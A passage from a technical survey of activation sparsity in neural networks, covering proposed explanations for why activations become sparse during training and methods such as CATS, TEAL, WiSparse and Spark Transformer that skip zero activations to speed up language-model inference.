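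When Li and colleagues replaced only some of the labels with random ones, the share of active neurons fell as the share of random labels rose to 70%. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) also reports that label noise produced sparse activations, in experiments ranging from a single neuron to a 20-layer image classifier.

In a simpler test, Li and colleagues trained networks with one ReLU layer and an output layer on images of handwritten digits and on random data. When the random examples never repeated, almost no neurons were active at the end of training. A likely reason is that the best prediction for random labels on new examples gives all ten classes the same probability, which a network can do with every neuron off. With a fixed set of random images, the share of active neurons was highest in networks just wide enough to start memorising them, and lower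 in both narrower and wider ones.

### Why the first training step shrinks activations

Li and colleagues suggest that sparsity comes from the training process itself, and they prove that training initially tends to shrink activations. Suppose the original ReLU layer is the last layer of a network. Neuron i has a pre-activation p (its value before ReLU), an activation a and output weights v. For a target y, the output and the squared error are

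$$f = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad \ell = \tfrac12 \lVert f - y\rVert^2$$

If neuron i is active, the gradient of the error with respect to its pre-activation is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i} = \langle f-y,\, v_i\rangle = a_i\lVert v_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\neq i} a_j\langle v_j, v_i\rangle - \langle y, v_i\rangle$$

Before training, the output weights are random. They average zero, are uncorrelated between neurons and don't depend on the target. The last two terms therefore average to zero over random draws of the weights, which leaves

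$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i}\right] = a_i\,\mathbb{E}\lVert v_i\rVert^2 > 0$$

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes neuron i's reading weights by −ηgx, where g is the gradient with respect to the neuron's pre-activation. This lowers the pre-activation on the same token by ηg‖x‖². Once the pre-activation is below zero, this token no longer produces a gradient that could raise it again.

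The expected error shows why this happens:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] = \tfrac12\lVert y\rVert^2 + \tfrac12\sum_j a_j^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert v_j\rVert^2$$

With random output weights, an active neuron adds a vector unrelated to the target, which on average increases the error. Li and colleagues prove that the expected gradient with respect to the neuron's activation is also positive for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models.

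The theorem describes the average gradient, and the gradients for individual neurons can have the opposite sign. In a layer with 3,072 neurons, half of them active, and 768 outputs, the random contribution from the other neurons is about 1.4 times as large as a neuron's own term when that neuron has a typical activation. If we ignore the target, the gradient would be positive for about 76% of such neurons and negative for the rest.

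The proof also holds only before the first update. Training then adjusts the output weights to the targets, so ⟨y, v⟩ no longer averages to zero. If a neuron's output weights point towards the target, this term can make the gradient negative and increase the activation. In practice, Li and colleagues found that the share of active neurons in T5 kept falling for some time after the first update before levelling off. In BERT, another language model, the average pre-activation started at zero and soon became negative.

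### Weight drift and squared ReLU

*Bug or Feature²* extends the proof to any layer of a deep ReLU network. For a given input, each later neuron either passes its value on or blocks it, so all later layers together act as a single matrix of output weights. These combined weights are no longer uncorrelated, but their correlations are zero or positive on average, so the extra terms in the gradient can only add to the downward push. The result is exact for squared error and approximate for cross-entropy.

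This push also affects the weights. A weight's gradient is the gradient of the pre-activation times the incoming activation. ReLU activations are never negative, so the weights they feed into tend to drift below zero. More pre-activations then become negative, which leads to more zeros. In a five-layer network trained on random inputs and targets, the average weight became negative with ReLU, SiLU and GELU in every layer except the first, whose inputs had not passed through an activation function.

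The table gives the share of negative pre-activations in several trained networks. MLP here means a plain network of fully connected layers, ResNet and MaxViT are image classifiers, and GPT-nano is a language model with 124 million parameters.

| Network | ReLU | GELU | SiLU | Squared ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, no normalisation | 70.8% | 63.6% | 61.0% | 8.0% (training failed) |
| MLP, RMSNorm | 68.4% | 64.5% | 62.3% | 65.3% |
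| MLP, LayerNorm | 68.6% | 67.2% | 65.4% | 62.5% |
| ResNet, batch normalisation | 43.6% | 43.0% | 43.6% | 0.0% (training failed) |
| MaxViT-Tiny | 79.8% | 70.5% | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| GPT-nano | 89.0% | 89.3% | not tested | 84.2% |

GELU leaves GPT-nano with as many negative pre-activations as ReLU does, in line with Mirzadeh and colleagues' results for Falcon and Llama.

*Bug or Feature²* concludes that normalisation suppresses the drift if it subtracts the mean. The table supports this for ResNet, where batch normalisation comes directly before the activation function. But LayerNorm also subtracts a mean, and the MLP with LayerNorm has almost as many negative pre-activations as the one without normalisation. When Li and colleagues removed batch normalisation from a ResNet, using a lower learning rate to keep training stable, sparsity changed little in most layers.

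It is also unclear how far negative weights explain sparsity in transformers. The input to the first matrix of a feed-forward layer is a normalised vector with both positive and negative entries, so negative weights don't automatically produce negative pre-activations. Training could still push pre-activations down by lowering the dot product between the weights and the average input.

Squared ReLU changes how strongly training pushes positive pre-activations down. In the setting of Li and colleagues' theorem, the expected gradient for a positive pre-activation p is p times E‖v‖² with ReLU and 2p³ times E‖v‖² with squared ReLU. The gradient with squared ReLU is therefore 18 times as large at p = 3, but only one-fiftieth as large at p = 0.1. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* reports preliminary experiments in which squared ReLU made large activations rarer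 but left many small ones and fewer exact zeros. GPT-nano also had fewer negative pre-activations with squared ReLU than with ReLU, even though its loss was lower with squared ReLU (3.251 against 3.290).

Squared ReLU also amplified rare, very large activations. The largest values in GPT-nano's second layer were 4 to 25 times as large as with ReLU and exceeded 1,000 in one of three runs. Capping activations at 50 removed these spikes and lowered the loss to 3.236.

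### Flat minima

A second line of work tries to explain why sparsity lasts beyond the start of training. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and many researchers think the randomness of gradient descent favours flat minima. *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2023) connected this preference to sparsity. A neuron well below ReLU's threshold outputs zero even if its input or weights change slightly, so a layer with fewer active neurons is less sensitive to such changes.

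A network could also become less sensitive by shrinking its weights, or by arranging them so that changes have little effect. Peng and colleagues argue against the first possibility because weights tend to grow during training. They also argue against the second, reporting that most nonzero eigenvalues of the relevant matrix in ViT and T5 were within a factor of 100 of each other for most of training. This leaves few directions in which changes have almost no effect.

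Their 2026 follow-up, *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, replaces the earlier inequalities with an exact equation. For one token, the loss gradient with respect to an active neuron's reading weights is gx, where g is the gradient with respect to its activation. For an inactive neuron it is zero. Adding up the squared lengths over all neurons, averaging over the training data and solving for the number of active neurons gives

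$$\mathbb{E}[\text{active neurons}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_K \ell\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x\rVert^2 g^2 \,\big|\, \text{active}\big]}$$

The numerator is the total squared gradient of the reading weights K, and the denominator is the average contribution of one active neuron. If the total is 12 and the average is 0.1, then 120 neurons are active.

The connection to flatness comes from the numerator. With a cross-entropy loss, if f is the probability the network gives to the correct label, then

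$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_K \ell\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}(H) + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\nabla_K^2 f)}{f}\right]$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its trace tr(H) measures how sharply the loss curves. The paper calls the right-hand side augmented flatness, although a lower value means a flatter loss. The second term would average to zero if labels occurred exactly as often as the network predicts, but they may not in the training data.

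The equation for active neurons assumes ReLU, a cross-entropy loss and no pre-activation of exactly zero, and it applies only to the training data. In a transformer, all tokens share the same weights, so the gradients from different tokens can partly cancel. The paper therefore uses a hypothetical network with a separate copy of the feed-forward weights for each token, and the numerator describes the curvature of that network.

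The equation is true whatever causes the sparsity, so the explanation depends on how the numerator and denominator change during training. The team measured both in a ReLU version of ViT trained on two image datasets. The numerator rose, so the loss became sharper by this measure, but the denominator rose faster, so the number of active neurons fell. For example, if the total in the earlier calculation doubled to 24 while the average quadrupled to 0.4, the number of active neurons would fall from 120 to 60. These measurements don't fit a simple account in which training finds flatter minima and sparsity results. The team acknowledges that it has no theoretical explanation for the trends.

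Flatness alone doesn't determine sparsity either. The rescaling described earlier, which multiplies the normalisation gains by c and divides the reading weights by c, keeps the same neurons active but multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by c².

The team used the equation to design three changes to the model. They kept the normalisation gains at 1 or above, added trainable biases to each token's input to make the gradients noisier, and replaced ReLU with a function that equals x + x²/2 for positive inputs. Its slope starts at 1 and rises, so, unlike with squared ReLU, the push towards zero doesn't fade for small activations. With all three changes, the share of active neurons on test data fell from 8.7% to 5.5% in ViT-Base and from 29.9% to 18.0% in T5-Base. ViT's accuracy fell by 0.6 points, while T5's loss improved slightly.

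The changes could work in other ways, so these results don't show that flatness was responsible. For instance, larger gains make the layer's input vector longer, so each training step moves the pre-activations further. This is similar to raising the learning rate, which also made Li and colleagues' two-layer networks sparser. The unmodified T5-Base result is a further sign that the training set-up matters. At 29.9%, it is about eleven times the 2.7% that Li and colleagues found, although both teams trained for 100,000 steps on text from the same collection.

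### Derivative sparsity

ReLU's output and slope are both zero for negative inputs, so its sparsity could arise because training favours small activations or because it favours the flat part of the function. To separate these explanations, *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* introduces derivative sparsity, the share of neurons where the activation function's slope is zero, which equals activation sparsity with ReLU.

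The team then trained ViT with activation functions whose flat part had a height of 1.6 or −1.6 instead of zero. In most layers, at least 70% of the pre-activations still ended up on the flat part. One of the functions crossed zero elsewhere, so pre-activations could have gathered there if training favoured small activations. The experiment suggests that flatness matters more than small activations, though the functions had abrupt changes of slope designed to strengthen the effect, and the model included the extra biases described above. Pre-activations may also get stuck on the flat part because they receive no gradient there to move them away.

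Derivative sparsity may explain why Li and colleagues found no activation sparsity in a version of BERT with tanh, a function that flattens out near 1 and −1. A zero slope improves efficiency because training can skip the neuron when computing gradients. For interpretability, it means a nonzero activation isn't always informative. A neuron that outputs 1.6 for most inputs adds the same vector each time, so only its departures from 1.6 can distinguish one input from another.

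### Sharpness-aware training and input noise

If flatness does cause sparsity, training that seeks flat minima directly should produce more sparsity. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues, 2023) studied one such method, sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step, the method first moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most, then uses the gradient at that point for the update. In a small two-layer ReLU network, this switched off many activations entirely.

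The gradient of such a network shows why. If the network has a single output f and neuron i has output weight c, then

$$\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 = \sum_i a_i^2 + \lVert x\rVert^2\sum_{i\ \text{active}} c_i^2$$

Sharpness-aware training approximately adds a penalty on the length of the loss gradient, which is the prediction error times the length of the output's gradient. Smaller activations and fewer active neurons both shorten the output's gradient. Andriushchenko and colleagues found a more complicated picture in deep networks. For ViT, they also measured the number of independent directions in which the features vary, which is not the same as sparsity. Halfway through ViT-B/16, 346 directions covered 99% of the variation with sharpness-aware training, compared with 412 with standard training.

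Adding random noise to the inputs also made activations sparse in many kinds of networks, as Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) found in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*. They show that the noise has the same effect as adding three terms to the loss, which together favour neurons that fire rarely and specialise in features that vary a lot across the dataset. Sparsity is again linked to robustness, since a neuron that stays off despite the noise doesn't pass it on.

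The explanations differ in what they cover:

| Explanation | Networks | Stage of training | Special conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random output weights | last ReLU layer | first step | none |
| Weight drift | any layer of a ReLU network | start | none |
| Flat minima | deep ReLU networks | all | relies on measured trends |
| Sharpness-aware training | two layers | all | modified training steps |
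| Input noise | deep networks | all | noise added by hand |

More than one of these explanations could be right. The first two have the strongest proofs for ordinary training but cover only its beginning. The flat-minima account covers all of training but does not explain the crucial trends. None of them predicts how sparse a given language model will be.

### Does sparsity show that neurons have meanings?

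ViT became sparse when trained on random images with unrelated labels, so a low activation ratio alone is not evidence that neurons represent meaningful features. The sparser of two networks has not necessarily learned more meaningful features either, because randomizing up to 70% of the labels made ViT sparser.

A defender of sparsity as evidence could reply that training pushes all activations down, while the data determine which neurons stay on. In the gradient formula above, the term ⟨y, v⟩ can keep a neuron active if its output helps predict the target. The active neurons in a trained model would then be the useful ones, even though the push towards zero is unrelated to meaning. Bricken and colleagues support this view with networks trained to reconstruct noisy photographs, whose neurons learned to respond to local patterns much as neurons in the brain's visual system do.

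The amount of sparsity also depends on the data. In Li and colleagues' tests, natural images gave denser early layers and sparser late layers than random images did, and Luo and colleagues found that sparsity changes with the amount of training text. But differences between real datasets can be small. In *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, 8.7% of ViT-Base's neurons were active after training on labelled images, and 9.2% after training to match images with captions. The data may therefore have more effect on which neurons fire than on how many fire.

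Even if the active neurons are the useful ones, they may not be interpretable. In a model trained on random labels, a useful neuron might respond to an arbitrary group of images that share a label. It could fire as rarely as a neuron that responds to dogs, but no short description would fit the images that activate it.

Li and colleagues' tests can't distinguish these cases, because they measured how many neurons were active in each layer but not what activated them. The tests also show only that sparsity can arise without meaningful data. In a model trained on real data, some of the sparsity could still come from the structure of the data.

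Language models need their own test, since Li and colleagues used only image data. One could train one copy of a model on ordinary text and another on the same text with its tokens shuffled, then compare how often their neurons fire and how well short descriptions predict when they fire. Shuffling keeps token frequencies the same, so neurons that detect single tokens might appear in both models, while neurons that respond to grammar or topics should appear only in the model trained on ordinary text. A later section describes a related test that applied sparse autoencoders to untrained models.

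## When skipped activations save time

A language model writes text one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to fetch almost every weight from its memory. Llama-2-7B has about 6.7 billion weights, which take up 13.5 gigabytes at two bytes each. An NVIDIA A6000 reads 768 gigabytes per second, so it needs at least 17.5 milliseconds to fetch them all and can write at most 57 tokens per second. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, measured 50.5 tokens per second. This work is memory-bound, meaning that fetching the weights takes far longer than the arithmetic. Each weight needs only one multiplication and one addition per token, and the GPU could do hundreds of these operations while it fetches one weight.

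A zero activation saves time because the GPU doesn't need to fetch the weights it would multiply by zero. If half of the weights are unnecessary for a token, the model could generate text up to twice as fast. Skipping these fetches helps less when the model is reading a prompt or being trained, because it processes many tokens together and uses each weight for all of them, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

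The layout of the weights also matters. A GPU fetches neighbouring numbers together, so skipping single numbers scattered through memory saves little. To skip columns efficiently, a program has to store the matrix column by column, and to skip rows it has to store it row by row.

The program must also determine which weights to skip before it fetches them. It can predict which neurons will be active, compute the gate first and use the result, or drop small values from a matrix's input, which is already available.

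### Predicting the active neurons

Deja Vu (Liu et al., 2023), a system for ReLU models, uses a small, separately trained network to predict which neurons in later layers will be active. This made OPT-175B about twice as fast. About 95% of the intermediate activations in such models are zero, so the predictor can select 20% of the neurons to avoid missing many of the active 5%, and the GPU still skips the other 80%.

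A SiLU model that needs half of its neurons has no such margin, because a predictor that selected four times as many as needed would select them all. This is one reason later methods for SiLU models don't use a predictor.

### Computing the gate first

*CATS* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) computes the whole gate vector and then sets its small values to zero. Each layer's cutoff is a percentile of the absolute values of its gate activations, measured on 500 text samples. When the model runs, the GPU skips the rows of the up-projection and the columns of the down-projection that correspond to the zeroed values.

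The table shows the average accuracy on eight tasks, without any retraining.

| Model | Original | 50% sparsity | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 69.9 | 68.9 | 67.1 | 43.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 65.9 | 64.3 | 61.4 | 47.6 |

At 50% sparsity, Llama-2-7B generated text about 18% faster and Mistral-7B about 21% faster, on one L40S GPU with a batch size of 1 (one text at a time).

These gains are small partly because the gate matrix, a third of the layer's weights, stays dense. As in the earlier count of multiplications, a layer with a fraction s of zeros in its gate vector still needs (3 − 2s)/3 of its weights. When fetching weights takes all the time, the highest possible speedup is

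$$\frac{3}{3-2s}$$

| Sparsity | Limit with a dense gate | Limit if all three matrices are sparse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5× | 2× |
| 70% | 1.9× | 3.3× |
| 90% | 2.5× | 10× |
| 95% | 2.7× | 20× |
| 100% | 3× | none |

Lee and colleagues came close to these limits in single feed-forward layers, with speedups of about 1.4 at 50% sparsity and 1.7 at 70%.

The rest of the model reduces the gain further. In Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward layers hold 67% of the weights in the transformer blocks, and two of their three matrices hold 45%, so skipping half of those two matrices skips 22% of the weights. Mistral-7B has smaller attention layers, so skipping the same share of the two matrices skips 27%. This is why Liu and colleagues put the model-wide sparsity of CATS at roughly 25%. Ideally, Llama-2-7B would run 1.29 times as fast and Mistral-7B 1.37 times as fast, but the measured figures are 1.18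 for Llama-2-7B and 1.21 for Mistral-7B.

### Thresholding the inputs of every matrix

TEAL (Liu et al.) applies a threshold to the input of each of the seven matrices in a block, including the four in the attention layer. Because the inputs are available before the multiplication starts, TEAL needs neither a predictor nor a dense gate. It sets its thresholds from a sample text, as CATS does.

The seven matrices in a block can have different sparsity levels. TEAL starts each block with no sparsity and tries a small increase in each matrix, with smaller steps for larger matrices. It keeps the increase that changes the block's output least, and repeats this until the block reaches its target sparsity. For Llama-3-8B, the search takes less than an hour on one A100 GPU. It usually gives the down-projection the most sparsity of the three feed-forward matrices, in line with the high critical sparsity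 of the intermediate vector.

The next table shows average accuracy on six tasks at different levels of model-wide sparsity, and the speedup at 50% sparsity. The timings are for a batch size of 1, with a prompt of about 5 tokens and up to 200 tokens of output.

| Model | Original | 40% | 50% | 65% | Speedup, A6000 | Speedup, A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 56.5 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 48.2 | 1.78× | 1.40× |
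| Llama-2-13B | 62.0 | 61.3 | 60.4 | 55.7 | 1.80× | 1.45× |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.1 | 66.2 | 63.4 | 52.6 | 1.63× | 1.33× |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.4 | 79.3 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 1.49× | 1.37× |

The 70-billion-parameter model ran on four A6000s or two A100s. Llama-3-8B gained less speed than Llama-2-7B, partly because its vocabulary is larger. TEAL leaves dense the final matrix, which turns the last vector into a score for every possible next token, and this matrix is four times as large in Llama-3-8B.

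At equal model-wide sparsity, TEAL raises perplexity much less than CATS does. At 25%, Llama-2-7B's perplexity rises from 5.07 to 5.09 with TEAL and to 5.52 with CATS. At 40%, it is 5.22 with TEAL and 43.8 with CATS. The gap at 40% is partly due to CATS having to zero about 90% of the gate activations to reach that level across the whole model. But TEAL also has an advantage within the up-projection, because the gate only partly determines a neuron's contribution. In one layer of Llama-3-8B, Liu and colleagues found a smaller error at every level of sparsity when they sparsified the up-projection's input than when they used the gate to sparsify its output.

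TEAL's accuracy figures come from tests that left part of each text dense. In tasks that score the probability of given answers, only the second half of the text was sparse, and in the grade-school mathematics test the whole prompt was dense. Thresholding the first few tokens damages the model much more than thresholding the rest, because later tokens attend to them unusually strongly. This restriction matters little in ordinary use, since the model can process the prompt densely and apply the thresholds only when generating text.

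### Better thresholds, and the effect of faster memory

TEAL considers only the size of an input, although a small input can matter if it meets large weights. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *WiSparse*, give an example from an attention layer in Llama-3.1-8B, where entry 2244 of the input is small but its column of weights is among the longest in the matrix. They score each entry as

$$s_i = |x_i|\,\lVert W_{:,i}\rVert^{\alpha}$$

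where the second factor is the length of the weight column and α is a number between 0 and 1.5, chosen separately for each matrix. With α = 0 the score is the same as TEAL's. With α = 1 it is the size of the entry's contribution to the output.

WiSparse also gives some blocks more sparsity than others. A search changes the sparsity of a few blocks at random, keeps the version whose predictions stay closest to the original model's, and repeats this 400 times. TEAL's step-by-step method then divides each block's sparsity among its matrices.

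At 50% sparsity, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 63.6 on six tasks with WiSparse and 59.6 with TEAL, compared with 65.6 for the dense model. More than half of WiSparse's lead over TEAL comes from one task, WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The dense model scored 52% on WiC, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while TEAL scored 37%. A score that far below chance on a yes-or-no task probably results from answers in the wrong format. On the other five tasks, the dense model averaged 68.2, WiSparse 66.2 and TEAL 64.1.

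Chen and colleagues extended TEAL's GPU code and timed it on an H20, which has faster memory than the GPUs in the TEAL tests. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same architecture, so their results are comparable across the three GPUs.

| GPU | Dense, tokens per second | 50% sparsity, tokens per second | Speedup | Share of time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A6000 | 45 | 74 | 1.63× | 39% |
| A100 | 101 | 134 | 1.33× | 25% |
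| H20 | 154 | 180 | 1.17× | 15% |

Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B ran about 21% faster on the H20. The abstract of *WiSparse* reports Mistral's 21.4% speedup alongside Llama's accuracy, but Llama's speedup was 17.2%.

The same sparsity saves less time when the dense model is already fast. Liu and colleagues point out that fixed overhead, such as creating the mask and combining partial results, matters more when memory is faster. On the A100, their code was 7 to 9% slower than the dense baseline when it skipped nothing. On the H20, arithmetic fell by 46% but time fell by only 15%, probably largely because of this overhead.

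Hou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ActTail*, set the sparsity of each matrix without any sample text. They examine the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which describe how strongly the matrix W amplifies different directions, and fit a power law to the largest ones. A heavy tail means that a few directions dominate, which the paper takes as a sign that the matrix has learned a lot of structure. Such matrices get less sparsity. (The paper's conclusion states the opposite, but its method and its theorem both point this way.)

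Compared with equal sparsity everywhere, ActTail lowered Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 5.94 to 5.86 at 60% sparsity, from 9.35 to 8.09 at 70% and from 36.4 to 28.4 at 80%. The dense model's perplexity is 5.11, so the largest improvements come where the sparse model is much worse than the dense one. The same is true of accuracy. At 70% sparsity, the six task scores average 49.6 with ActTail and 47.3 with equal sparsity, against 62.7 for the dense model. (For the two sparse versions, the paper prints averages more than eight points higher than its individual scores imply.) Hou and colleagues didn't compare ActTail with TEAL's own search or measure speed.

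### Several texts at once

Servers usually generate text for many users at the same time, because a weight that the GPU has fetched for one user costs little extra to use for another. Sparsity is less useful in this setting, because the GPU can only leave a weight in memory if none of the texts needs it. If a share p of neurons is active on each token, independently of the other tokens, then a batch of B tokens needs a share

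$$1 - (1-p)^B$$

| Active on one token | Batch of 4 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 15% | 72% |
| 5% | 19% | 81% | 100% |
| 50% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

With 5% of neurons active, a layer with a dense gate could run up to 2.7 times as fast for a single token, but only 1.15 times as fast for a batch of 32.

Real tokens share more neurons than this calculation assumes, as the counts over whole batches in ReLU models showed. Liu and colleagues examined one down-projection in Llama-2-7B in which TEAL skips about 60% of the columns for a single text. For four texts at once, they could skip about 38% with the same error by choosing the columns whose inputs were smallest on average. If the texts had needed independent sets of columns, only 13% (0.6⁴) would have been unnecessary for all four.

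A GPU could also fetch every weight that at least one text in the batch needs and then, for each text, skip the multiplications it doesn't need. This saves arithmetic, which is the bottleneck in large batches. But GPUs have special circuits for multiplying dense blocks of numbers, and these are so fast that skipping multiplications in an irregular pattern often takes longer than doing them all.

### Retraining with ReLU

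Very sparse activations save the most time, so a developer could replace a model's SiLU with ReLU and train the model further, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did with Llama 7B.

Lee and colleagues found that switching Mistral-7B to ReLU without further training lowered its average on the eight tasks from 69.9 to 32.3, which is worse than with CATS at 90% sparsity. ReLU removes all negative values, including those large in magnitude, but keeps even the smallest positive values. Training for ten epochs on each of three tasks, with only 1% of the parameters allowed to change, wasn't enough to repair the damage. The ReLU version then averaged 71.3% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for CATS at 90% sparsity and 90.7% for the original model after the same training.

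This test used little retraining. Retraining usually takes much longer, up to hundreds of billions of tokens according to Liu and colleagues. More careful training can recover most of the lost quality, but *Spark Transformer* notes that the result is often less sparse and gives the example of a LLaMA 7B with 25% of its neurons active. With a dense gate and 25% activity, a feed-forward layer could run at up to twice its normal speed, compared with up to 1.5 times for CATS at 50%. That improvement may not justify the training for someone who wants to run a released model a little faster, but a developer who is training a model anyway would need much less extra computation.

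### Models with a built-in predictor

*Spark Transformer* is a design from Google for models that are sparse from the start. The team trained a version of Gemma-2 2B with the original data and procedure, but changed the feed-forward layer to

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = V\Big(\mathrm{GELU}\big(\mathrm{Top}_k(K_1^{\top} x_{1:r})\big) \odot \big(K_2^{\top} x_{r+1:d}\big)\Big)$$

The input x has d = 2,304 entries. The layer multiplies the first r = 1,024 of them by K₁ to get one score for each of its 13,824 neurons, and keeps roughly the 8% of neurons with the highest scores. It processes the remaining entries and the output weights only for those neurons. The scores serve as the predictor, and they need no extra parameters or separate training because they are part of the layer's normal computation.

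The layer needs about 28% of its original multiplications, most of them to compute the scores. The model also limits attention to at most 256 earlier tokens. For a text of 8,000 tokens, the two changes together reduce the arithmetic per token to 40% of Gemma-2's, while results on standard benchmarks stay close to Gemma-2's.

In shorter training runs, simpler changes did worse than the Spark layer. Switching to ReLU or keeping only the top 8% of neurons clearly hurt the model, and squared ReLU saved too little arithmetic. The top-8% version was the Spark layer without its built-in predictor, so splitting the input to form that predictor seems to improve quality as well as speed. The team has no explanation for this.

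With a batch size of 1, skipping the zeros made the Spark model 1.35 to 1.79 times as fast on a 16-core CPU, depending on prompt length, and 1.25 to 1.40 times as fast on an NVIDIA T4, a low-end GPU. These speedups are relative to the same model with the zeros included in the computation. On a 4-core CPU, Spark took 86 milliseconds per generated token and Gemma-2 took 141, so Spark was 1.64 times as fast. For long prompts, most of the gain comes from attention rather than the feed-forward layers.

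On the same CPU, the model also processed prompts 1.86 times as fast, in groups of 64 tokens. By the formula above, if 8% of the neurons are active on each token, a group of 64 needs more than 99% of them. Skipping each token's unnecessary multiplications can still save time, even if the group uses every weight, because a CPU has much less arithmetic capacity than a GPU.

Google's Gemma 3n, a 2025 model for phones and laptops, uses a similar cutoff. Its published configuration sets a 95% sparsity target for the first ten layers and leaves the others dense. The model applies the cutoff to an ordinary gate, which it has to compute in full, so the limit of 2.7 applies to the feed-forward part of those ten layers.

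### GPU code for batches and training

Cetin and colleagues wrote GPU code for large batches, where it is hardest to run faster than dense multiplication. Sparse formats usually pack all of a token's nonzero values into one row. This packing requires the whole row, but GPUs compute a matrix product in small tiles, each processed independently. The new format packs the nonzero values within each tile, so the step that computes the gate can write its result directly in packed form. A second step then computes the rest of the layer for only the neurons active for each token.

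Without the team's penalty on large activations, a gated ReLU model with 1.5 billion parameters had only 911 of its 5,632 neurons (16%) active per token. At the recommended penalty, fewer than 30 were active. The table compares penalised models run with the new code against unpenalised models run densely, all on H100 GPUs.

| Parameters | Accuracy, dense and sparse | Processing text | Energy per token | Training | Peak training memory |
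|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4, 40.4 | 17.0% faster | −11.8% | 1.5% slower | −19.2% |
| 1 billion | 44.6, 44.7 | 18.1% faster | −14.6% | 7.1% faster | −25.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4, 46.2 | 18.8% faster | −15.0% | 11.6% faster | −28.1% |
| 2 billion | 49.1, 48.8 | 20.5% faster | −17.0% | 21.9% faster | +22.3% |

The team processed more text at once when training the largest model, which raised its memory use and may also account for part of its faster training.

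A 20% gain is small for a model with more than 99% sparsity. If the feed-forward layers took two-thirds of the dense model's time and the gate stayed dense, skipping almost all the other computation in those layers would make the model 1.8 times as fast. Irregular memory access and sparse steps that can't use the GPU's dense-multiplication circuits therefore take away much of the possible gain. Still, these results show that sparsity can help with large batches, which speedups for single texts don't show.

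They also qualify the statement in *BitSparse* that methods which skip weights don't carry over to training, because different tokens activate different neurons. Together, the tokens in a training batch do need nearly all the weights, but each token still needs few multiplications.

*BitSparse* itself uses sparsity to save memory. During training, a model has to keep its activations until it computes the gradients. *BitSparse* stores one bit per activation to record whether it is zero, then stores the nonzero values in full. At 92.7% sparsity, a 16-bit activation takes an average of 2.2 bits, and the gradients stay the same apart from rounding. Other parts of the model also need memory, so total memory per token falls by about 30% in Nemotron-H-8B.

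The computation remains dense, so training gets faster only if the freed memory is used. In a small squared-ReLU model, a training step took 7.67 seconds with *BitSparse* and 7.43 without it. Holding twice as many sequences in memory at once, which standard training couldn't do, reduced the *BitSparse* time to 7.42 seconds. That gain over standard training is negligible, and the main benefit is being able to train on a smaller GPU.

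### Sparsity within experts

Most of the largest recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which already skip most of their weights. Park, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution*, also skipped neurons inside the chosen experts. They tested eight released models without retraining and measured the highest sparsity at which each kept 95% of its average score. This ranged from 26.5% in Granite-1B-A400M to 90.8% in the 400-billion-parameter Llama-4-Maverick. Critical sparsity uses a stricter threshold of 99%, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

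Some models have a shared expert that processes every token, and its neurons matter more than those of the other experts. When the team left the shared expert intact in Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the model needed fewer than 2% of the neurons in the other chosen experts to stay above the 95% threshold.

The team built its method into vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The method computes the gate densely, applies a threshold and gathers the weights of the remaining neurons. A single mixture-of-experts layer ran up to 2.5 times as fast on an RTX 4090, 2.0 times on an H200 and 1.8 times on an MI355X. The largest gains came at batch sizes between 16 and 128.

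A batch of 64 tokens reduces the savings from sparsity less in a mixture-of-experts model, because each expert processes only some of the tokens. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B sends each token to 8 of its 256 experts, so each expert receives only two of the 64 tokens on average. When a batch is too large for sparsity to help, the program switches to dense computation.

The gains were much smaller for the whole model. At a target of 85% sparsity, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B ran up to 1.2 times as fast on the H200 and 1.1 times on the MI355X, and its average score fell from 70.9 to 67.5. The mixture-of-experts layers take only about 45% of the running time, so even making those layers 1.8 times as fast makes the whole model at most 1.25 times as fast. Moderate sparsity can also slow a layer down, as on the MI355X with a batch of 128, where a layer with a 60% target was 8% slower than the dense version.

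### Compared with quantisation and speculative decoding

Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, also reduces the time spent fetching weights, and it can save more than sparsity does. Going from 16 bits to 4 leaves a quarter of the data to fetch, while 50% sparsity leaves half. Quantisation also works just as well when the texts in a batch need different neurons.

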